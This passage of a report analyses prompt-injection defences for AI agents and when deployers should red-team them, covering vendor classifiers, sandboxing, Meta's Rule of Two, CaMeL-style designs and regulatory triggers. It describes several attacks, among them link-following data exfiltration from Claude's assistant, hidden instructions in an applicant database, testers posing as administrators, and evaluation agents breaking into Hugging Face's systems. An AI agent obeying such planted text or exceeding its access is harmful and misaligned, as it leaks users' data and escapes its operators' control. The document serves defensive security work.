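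A confirmation prompt works better if it is rare and shows the user something specific. OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check either blocks the transmission or shows the user exactly what would be sent. Showing the user this information wouldn't help if the attack had already deceived them. If a hidden instruction has put false bank details into the assistant's summary, the user may approve a payment to the wrong account even after reading the whole confirmation prompt.

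Sandboxing runs the agent's code in an isolated environment that can reach only some files and network addresses. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. The agent has to name the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval opens those sites for that command alone. The sandbox blocks connections to any other site even if an attack goes undetected, but a model still decides which sites to open.

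In August 2026, Willison discussed a case where auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that anyone running an agent that might attract attackers should use a sandbox and restrict outgoing connections. A sandbox is less useful for an email assistant, whose job is to send text to other people. Blocking unknown websites wouldn't stop it from forwarding a private message to a stranger through the company's own mail server.

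### What comes with the product and what comes with the API

The major vendors all combine several of these layers. Anthropic uses two classifiers in its Chrome extension, one for incoming content and one for every action. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* lists sandboxing, monitoring and protection against data theft through web addresses, and adds an optional setting for people at higher risk. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that this setting, Lockdown Mode, disables certain tools that an attacker could exploit rather than trying to judge each attack.

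Microsoft combines firmly worded system prompts with spotlighting, its method of marking untrusted text, and a scanner called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to control where it can go. Google's Gemini app uses training and scanning, asks users for confirmation, and removes suspicious links. For Chrome's agent, Google added a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal without reading the web page. Meta's LlamaFirewall is open-source software that deployers run themselves. It includes the PromptGuard scanner and a model that checks the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's task.

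Many of these protections are built into finished products, such as browser extensions or coding agents. A company that writes its own assistant usually uses the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets far fewer protections. The table shows the difference for Anthropic.

| Layer | Anthropic's own products | Claude through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Included | Included |
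| Marking untrusted text | Included | Developer must put outside content in tool results |
| Scanning incoming content | Included in Claude Code and the Chrome extension | Automatic for the computer use tool; otherwise the developer builds it |
| Checking proposed actions | Included in the Chrome extension and in Claude Code's auto mode | Developer builds it |
| Asking the user | Included | Developer builds it |
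| Sandboxing | Available for shell commands in Claude Code | Developer sets it up |

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the main exception. When a developer uses this tool, which lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, classifiers scan what the tool returns. If they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. For other tools, Anthropic suggests that developers build their own scanner by sending each tool's output to a small, cheap model first. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise tells developers to be careful with user input and calls to outside tools. Developers can also take a middle course by building on the software behind Claude Code and turning on auto mode there.

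Platform safeguards can make a large difference. In Anthropic's November 2025 test of its Chrome extension, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, compared with 1.4% with the improved safeguards on. The older Sonnet 4 with those safeguards had a rate of 2.0%, much better than the newer model without them. A deployer who builds an email assistant on Opus 4.5 through the API doesn't get the extension's safeguards, so the 8.0% figure is the relevant one unless the deployer adds comparable protections.

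### When two layers protect better than one

Anthropic claims that its input probe and action classifier strengthen each other, because an attack has to get past both. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%. The chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed}).$$

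If the two layers fail independently, the second misses 10% of the 5% of attacks that get past the first, so 0.5% succeed. If every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, 5% succeed and the second layer adds nothing. Over 100 separate attempts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 5% chance each time, that rises to over 99%.

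The layers will probably share some failures, because both are often language models, perhaps from the same company and with similar training. Both may classify an email that reads like a routine office memo as harmless. An adaptive attacker also searches for text that gets past the whole system, and so concentrates on weaknesses the layers share.

Figures from Anthropic's study of permission prompts allow a rough check of whether people and auto mode's classifier fail independently. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had stopped only 6 of those, or 5%. Of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, the testers had stopped 137, or 15%. If the failures had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. People were therefore less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. These were dangerous commands rather than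 hidden instructions, but the same calculation applies to any pair of layers.

A test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 supports the same conclusion for injections. Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, 90.93% of attempts succeeded without probes and 18.21% with them, so the probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The same proportion would have cut the success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that could beat the more resistant model were also harder for the probes to detect, or perhaps Sonnet 5 responded less to the warnings. Either way, assuming the probes would work as well on Sonnet 5 as on Opus 5 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of four.

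A protection against one danger can also weaken the defence against another. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier meant to stop people from misusing it for cyberattacks. When the classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the same coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The switch made no difference on a different set of attacks, so a deployer couldn't have predicted the effect from the list of protections.

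Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Anthropic hides tool outputs from its action classifier, so the text that fooled the agent can't directly fool the classifier. However, Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that has hijacked the agent might still get past the classifier, for example by steering the agent towards an action that looks like part of the user's task. A fixed limit on outgoing connections is more clearly independent of the model's judgment, because no wording in an email can change it. It can still fail for other reasons, such as an administrator allowing too many sites.

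### What the vendor can't know

Vendors acknowledge that prompt injection remains a risk. OpenAI expects that it, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved, and Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Anthropic also warns in its current instructions that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations. A deployer can still rely on the vendor's protections if the remaining risk is small and a successful attack would do little harm.

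A more serious problem is that the vendor doesn't know what the deployer's tools do. Auto mode trusts only the current project and its linked code repositories until someone changes its settings, because Anthropic can't know which other servers belong to the company. It also can't know that a tool called "update supplier" changes where next month's payments go, or that a shared folder is open to outside contractors. A platform's protections can work as designed and still miss a dangerous combination. According to PYMNTS, the security firm AppOmni was able to manipulate assistants in ServiceNow, a business software platform, into recruiting more powerful agents that could change records and send emails, even though the built-in protections were on.

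The vendors expect deployers to work on agent security themselves. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large labs, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Anthropic tells developers to red-team their own agents before release by planting injections in documents, emails and tool outputs. It says they should check that Claude ignores the injections and that their own screening and confirmation steps catch the rest.

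That advice falls short of formal red-teaming, since it includes nothing about adaptive attackers or a pass criterion, but it does mean that Anthropic doesn't consider its own testing sufficient for a custom agent. Relying on the platform is much easier to justify for an employee who uses a vendor's finished product to summarise mail, with the standard tools and all the protections on, because the vendor has tested something close to that arrangement. But only the deployer can test an assistant that reaches the company's own payment system through a tool the company wrote last month.

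## The view that access should be limited before anything is tested

On this view, a company should decide what an agent can access before testing it, because if a hijacked agent can't reach anything valuable, it matters little how often attackers hijack it. For example, a company that has written a payment tool can test the assistant that will use it, but it should first decide whether an assistant that reads strangers' email should have the tool at all.

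The argument starts from the fact that an attacker can keep trying. Even if a company's defences stop 99% of injected emails, one of the first 100 will probably get through, and if the defences improve, the attacker can send more. Without the payment tool, the assistant can't pay the attacker however many emails arrive. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that advertise 95% detection, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

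Limits on access also help when there is no attacker. Microsoft's June 2026 post *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user can also happen through a prompt injection or the model's own mistake.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch the private data and send it out. One of his examples is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that combined all three in a single tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code, and submit changes that exposed that code. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do that for a customer who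 combines tools from several makers.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it leaves out an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers those cases as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
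- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the deployer must supervise the agent, either by having a person approve its actions or by using some other reliable check.

Meta applies the three permitted pairs to a hypothetical Email-Bot. With B and C, the bot can access the user's private mail and send replies, but it reads new messages only from trusted senders such as close friends. With A and C, it can read anything and act freely, but only in a test environment with no real data. With A and B, it can read the whole inbox, but it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

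An agent can also change pairs partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with web access and no private data (A and C). When it needs the company's internal systems, it loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to them (A and B). It can't switch back because the web pages are still in its context. If one of them contained a hidden instruction, restoring communication would let the attacker get the company's data out.

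Saved notes complicate this, because a planted note can carry an attacker's text into a session that is supposed to start clean. In an annotated copy of Meta's post, the security site mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and expects the answer to be crucial for agents with a lasting scratch pad.

### The email assistant has all three properties by stage 2

The table applies the rule to the four-stage assistant. Every stage has A and B because the inbox holds both strangers' messages and the user's private ones.

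| Stage | Way to act or send data out (C) | A limit that restores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads and summarises mail | None intended, but images and links can carry data | Block images and links that the model writes |
| 2. Browses the web | Web addresses | Browse in a separate session without the mailbox, or restrict which addresses the assistant can open |
| 3. Sends mail, edits the calendar | Messages and invitations | Approved recipients only, or a person checks each draft |
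| 4. Pays and runs code | Payments and programs | Pay only accounts on a list the agent can't edit; run code without network access or private files |

The assistant already has all three properties at stage 2, because a web address can carry text from the inbox to an attacker's site. A deployer who thinks of browsing as a kind of reading would expect the trouble to begin at stage 3.

Restricting the addresses is harder than it looks. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul extracted private details from Claude's chat assistant, which remembers earlier conversations. Anthropic had designed the assistant's browsing tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This blocked the obvious attack, in which the model adds private data to the end of an address. But Paul discovered that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. He wrote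 on his site that the assistant had to authenticate itself by finding its user's profile, one letter at a time, through a series of alphabetical links. Claude followed the links without writing any addresses itself, and the order in which it followed them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the site's log. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. Removing it works well at stage 2, where few users would miss the ability to open an address the model made up, but at stage 3 the outgoing channel is the feature the user asked for.

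### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

Some designs let an agent keep more of its tools by controlling how untrusted text can affect them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a dual-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and selects the tools but never processes outside content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

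CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Suppose the user asks the stage 4 assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The privileged model writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the privileged model can't see and asks the quarantined model to extract the two values. If the email also contains a hidden order to forward the inbox to a stranger, the assistant won't forward it, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one.

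The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks those records and allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software turns the program into a map of its possible runs and tests the map against rules such as

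$$\mathbf{AG}\,\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point of every possible run", and a tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. If a program could break the rule, the software rejects it before the agent calls any tool and sends the privileged model a description of what to repair. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the company from paying a genuine invoice with details taken from an email, so the company would need to take the account and the amount from its own records.

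Records of who may read a value can also stop leaks through a channel that a sandbox has to permit, such as email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Microsoft gives an example with no attacker at all. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. A reply written after reading both messages may go only to people entitled to read both:

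$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity. But if the plan has branches, an attacker can still influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake button can lead such an agent to take a dangerous branch that its own plan contains.

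The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. They had switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests, and a suitable policy might have blocked the email.

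### What the separation costs

A privileged model that can't read outside content has to plan without knowing what the agent will find. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on a set of industrial tasks that a coordinator divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may be smaller for stronger models because they are better at writing programs for data they haven't seen. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut ordinary task completion on AgentDojo by more than half with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

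CaMeL does worse on open-ended tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) noticed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 that all do. In some, a shop asks the agent to log in first or emails it a one-time code. On these 60 tasks, CaMeL let no attack succeed, but it completed no tasks with any of the four main models tested. Without defences, GPT-4o completed 53%. DRIFT, which also plans first but can revise its plan, completed 30% with GPT-4o and let 0.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 37.8% for the undefended agent.

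The loss is hard to avoid because some users want the agent to follow instructions it finds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. On tasks like that, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 43.3% when the user had named the action and all its details. Several restrictive designs allow only read-only tools for such requests, which blocks the attacker but leaves much of the list undone.

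Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks against ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and updates the limits during the task, reduced completion by at most 7 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 7.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. But on Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, Progent with GPT-4o completed only 6.7%. A deployer whose assistant does a few predictable jobs can therefore set much stricter limits than one whose users ask for anything.

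Mainstream products had adopted these designs only in part by late 2026. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the second model that vets the Chrome agent's actions. But the planning model still reads web pages, so Parker calls it inherently vulnerable. Chrome supplements this vetting with fixed rules, including one that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

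Microsoft has gone further, though only for developers who opt in. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company's agent-building toolkit now includes FIDES, which labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy and can send untrusted text to a quarantined model. FIDES doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a malicious bug report, obeys it and opens a file of passwords. FIDES then blocks the agent from posting a public comment, because private data has entered its context. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public by default. An experimental version in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent enforces policies for only some tools.

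### NVIDIA's case for controls outside the model

Most deployers can find something to restrict without a research design. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports that the company's AI Red Team kept finding the same four failures during six months of attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time.

Many agents had no access control of their own. They held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so the testers could use those credentials and often copy them. Other agents had tools that let them run any command. Lists of approved commands gave little protection, because routine commands such as running a test suite or installing a package can execute whatever code an attacker has put in the tests or the package. Sometimes an agent that could only write files was enough to get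 an attacker's code run, since another program might later run the file.

Many agents also had unrestricted outgoing connections, which let the testers send data out and control the agent's machine directly. Where a deployer had blocked these connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent and restart the session whenever it began to refuse, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. The fourth failure was leaving passwords and access tokens where the agent could read them. Even when the network limits held, the testers could often coax the agent into revealing these credentials in the chat, a little at a time.

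NVIDIA concludes that the first line of defence should be fixed controls that the agent can't change. The most common protection its testers found was a system prompt with instructions to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. Both depend on a language model's judgment, and the testers could often get past them by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine.

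Many of these attacks came from people who could talk to the agent, so they are better evidence about insiders than about a stranger who can only send an email. NVIDIA also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, the advice on passwords applies directly to the email assistant, because a hijacked agent can't reveal a password it never had.

### Where limits fall short

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, thought there was a strong case that the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available, but he soon found a fault in it. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. Willison objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads replies to a company's social media account and posts answers may have no private data, but an instruction hidden in a reply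 could make it post a link to a scam. One of the rule's authors replied that B covers any system that matters, not only private data, and that the rule is a minimum bar. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". If B is read that way, the company's account is itself a sensitive system, and the agent has all three properties. This answers the objection only for deployers who recognise which of their systems matter.

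They also have to decide which inputs to trust. The mbgsec commentary calls this the big problem with Meta's email example, because spam and private messages arrive in the same inbox. Limiting the assistant to email from trusted senders helps, but it fails if someone breaks into a trusted sender's account or a colleague forwards the forged invoice to ask whether it is real.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than the rule implies. A company could give the stage 4 assistant every tool, add an "approve" button and claim to comply. Most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a dangerous command, and Meta itself warns that a user may confirm blindly. Microsoft would use labels to reduce the number of prompts. The user would see one only when, for instance, information is about to reach someone new, and the prompt would show who that is. Fewer prompts should leave people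 more attentive to each one. For payments, limiting the assistant to a fixed list of accounts is still safer than relying on a tired employee's approval.

Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents less serious harm, such as false information in the agent's answer. A stage 1 assistant with images and links blocked satisfies the rule but can still give its user a false summary.

Better models could eventually make strict limits unnecessary. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running tests. The result has made him more eager to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

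Access limits also need testing. NVIDIA's deployers learned from a red team which controls they were missing, and attackers have found holes in existing controls, several of which Willison describes. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved sites, but the list included Anthropic's own file service, so a hidden instruction could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Salesforce allowed its agent's replies to load images from a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers bought the domain.

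Testing an access limit takes less guesswork than testing a model's resistance to prompt injection. Testers can assume that the attacker already controls the model, so they don't have to find wording that fools it. They can try every tool, address and recipient the model can reach, and record what gets out. They need adaptive attacks only where a model, or a person reading its summary, decides whether to lift the limit.

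## The view that rules should fix the trigger in advance

Adaptive testing, platform protections and access limits all leave someone, usually the deployer, to decide when a formal test is due. On this view, the company, its industry or a legislature should settle that in advance with a written rule. The rule names a trigger, a condition that obliges the deployer to run a formal red-team exercise. The trigger might be that the agent gets its first tool that can move money, or that 12 months have passed since the last test.

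### Why the deployer's judgement may not be enough

A deployer pays for a test now, while the losses that the test prevents come later and fall partly on other people. Suppose a formal test of the stage 4 email assistant costs $20,000 and would prevent $50,000 of losses on average. If customers and suppliers would bear 70% of those losses, the company saves only $15,000 by testing. More generally, suppose a test costs $C$ and prevents an expected loss of $B$, of which the company would bear a share $s$. A company that counts only its own money skips every test for which

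$$sB < C < B,$$

even though each of those tests is worth more than it costs.

An agent's access also tends to grow in small steps. A team lets its email assistant draft replies, then send them to colleagues, then send them to anyone. No single step seems big enough to justify hiring red-teamers, so the team keeps postponing the test without ever deciding against it. A rule that requires testing when the agent gets its first tool for sending mail outside the company applies however small that step seems.

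Fixed triggers also give outsiders something to check. A customer, an insurer or a regulator can compare the date when a payment tool went live with the date of the last test, but can't do much with a manager's private opinion that the risk was low. These arguments are about incentives and aren't evidence of how often companies postpone tests. Still, although choosing the condition is the hard part, a well-chosen trigger places little burden on a careful deployer, which would have tested at about the same time anyway.

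### Training compute and model capability

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the makers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them, and the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale danger to public health, safety, security or rights. The European Commission presumes it when a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

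$$\text{operations} \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, just over the line.

A maker can work this out before training starts, which leaves little room for argument about whether a test is due. But a deployer that connects the model to its payment system does no training, so the number stays the same. Even a company that retrains a model on its own data doesn't automatically take on the maker's duties, according to the European Commission. The duty therefore requires tests of the model but not of the assistant a company builds with it.

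AI companies' safety frameworks base their triggers on capability instead of compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

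GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the higher threshold. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, rechecked it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and started a new round of red-teaming. It released Astra two days later.

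The threshold did lead OpenAI to take expensive steps that it might otherwise have put off. It wasn't the reason for every such step, because a two-week pause in some training followed a separate incident, in which agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical, so the damage came from a model without the top rating.

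Even in this framework, reaching a threshold doesn't oblige OpenAI to commission formal red-teaming. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations, while red-teaming by human experts is one of the "deep dives" that an internal committee may request. OpenAI also decides whether a release warrants having outsiders test the safeguards.

The rating describes what a model could do as an attacker, but a deployer worried about forged invoices needs to know how easily a stranger can hijack it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lower rating. A hijacked Astra might do more damage, but the framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Conley and Chang point out that Anthropic's public risk reports similarly focus on catastrophic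 capabilities.

OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as letting customers retrain it or adding major features. A new tool could qualify, but only if OpenAI adds it.

### Area of use

The EU AI Act also classifies some systems as "high-risk", based mainly on what people use them for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas this category covers. Conley and Chang read Article 15 as requiring robustness and cybersecurity tests for these systems. They add that the Act doesn't specify whether the attacker in those tests may adapt over several turns.

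None of this is in force yet, because the legislature postponed it. Supporters of fixed triggers worry about this kind of delay when deployers decide when to test. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment that delayed these duties took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of them would have started. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months late, for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

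Area of use is a reasonable guide to who might get hurt, but it doesn't reliably show what an agent can do. A system that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk even if it had no tools. The stage 4 email assistant, which can pay bills and run code, would probably fall outside the category if the company used it only for ordinary office work.

### Guidance on agents and their tools

Singapore comes closest to a trigger based on tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists factors that make an agent riskier, including access to outside systems, the power to change data as well as read it, and actions that are hard to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

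IMDA recommends testing every agent before launch and running attacks specific to its use. For later changes, it suggests that organisations define in advance what will prompt a review, such as "tool modifications". A review is less than a red-team exercise, however. IMDA would give small prompt changes a light review and a new model or more autonomy a full one, but it doesn't say how thorough a review a new tool needs. IMDA's framework is also voluntary. When the first version came out in January 2026, MDDI announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents.

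In one of IMDA's case studies, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, went further than IMDA's advice and tied red-teaming to an expansion of tool access, though no law required it. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, it built a sandbox and a list of approved tools, and used red-teaming to check that these controls held against outside attackers. It is now extending the agents to other agencies, with a few approved tools at a time.

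American and British guidance is less specific about when a deployer must test. CAISI calls red-teaming competitions a valuable way to measure security and wants evaluations to keep changing as attackers do, but it doesn't name an event that makes a test compulsory. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes penetration testing but lets each organisation decide how often to do it. David C's rule of thumb for estimating damage, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, helps a deployer decide what to connect but doesn't specify when testing is due.

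OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, includes tool misuse among its top ten risks for agentic applications. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a guide to red-teaming agents. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summarises the guide as covering 12 kinds of threat, from hijacked permissions to poisoned memory, with practical steps for each. Both documents can help testers plan an exercise, but they don't establish when a company must run one.

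### Two older rules from finance

Banks and shops have faced compulsory testing for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires threat-led penetration testing of financial firms that supervisors select, partly for their importance to financial stability. The testers study who is likely to attack the firm and how, then imitate those attackers on the live systems behind its critical functions. This is very close to formal red-teaming. Each selected firm must be tested at least every three years, unless its supervisor sets a different interval, so a bank that gives an agent a payment tool just after one test could wait almost three years for the next.

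The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers businesses that handle card data. It requires an external penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications, according to WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. Staff may do the testing if they are qualified and organisationally independent. The same schedule applies to tests from inside the network.

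Service providers that keep card data on a separate part of their network face a stricter rule. They must test that separation every six months and after any change to it, as the PCI Security Standards Council explains in *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. The separation serves much the same purpose as an access limit on an agent, so the rule is a good precedent for retesting such a limit whenever someone changes it.

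The standard's current testing requirement doesn't give examples of a "significant change." The previous version did, such as a new web server or an operating system upgrade. In *Penetration Testing – What's New in the PCI DSS v4.0*, the security firm GuidePoint guesses that the council feared companies would treat any list as complete. The Cloud Security Alliance found the older versions ambiguous and welcomed the explanation of the phrase elsewhere in version 4.0. It lists changes that a company must at least consider, including new software and changes in how card data flows. An agent's new tool could easily be both if the agent works with card data. However, a conventional penetration test might satisfy the rule without anyone sending the agent a hidden instruction.

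Of the rules and frameworks in the table, only Singapore's lists a change of tools as a trigger, and that change triggers a review.

| Rule | What sets it off | What follows | Names tools as a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute, as a sign of systemic risk | Maker must test the model adversarially | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Model capability, or a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model | Evaluations, then safeguards above a threshold | No |
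| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly area of use | Robustness and cybersecurity duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Singapore's framework | Launch, or a change such as a new model or modified tools | Recommended tests before launch and a review after changes | Yes, for the review |
| DORA | Three years, for selected firms | Threat-led penetration test | No |
| Payment-card standard | 12 months, or a significant change | Penetration test | No, but a new tool may count as a change |

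### Cisco's numbers

Cisco proposes triggers that depend on test results. Besides publishing results for each attack strategy, Conley and Chang suggest two gates for each new model release. An organisation would hold a release for review if the attack success rate rose by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most successful attack techniques or the three weakest content types, such as hate speech. It would also review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 points.

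The 3-point figure has a statistical basis. The widest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate was 2.11 points either way. Conley and Chang set the gate above that so that chance alone would seldom trip it. But comparing two releases involves the error in both results. If the two runs are independent, the margin for the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.11^2 + 2.11^2} \approx 2.98 \text{ points},$$

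which leaves almost no room to spare.

The margin is also for a model's overall rate, while the gate applies to each technique separately, using only some of the prompts. The most successful technique, impersonation, worked 37.5% of the time across all the models. Suppose a company tests it with 100 prompts per release. An unchanged model would then seem more than 3 points worse in roughly 30% of comparisons. With six such checks, false alarms would be common. Reusing the same prompts would probably reduce the noise, and a larger set certainly would, but a company should calculate the margin for its own test before copying the number.

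Conley and Chang give much less reason for the 15-point gate. They report that it picks out eight of their 15 models, but that doesn't justify the rule. The gate picks out Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all at 7.9%, because its single-turn rate was much higher. It passes Claude Opus 4.6, which had a multi-turn rate of 16.2%, and would also pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. A vendor could even get GPT-5.4 through by raising its single-turn rate from 2.7% to 10%, which would make the model worse but bring the gap between its two rates just under 15 points.

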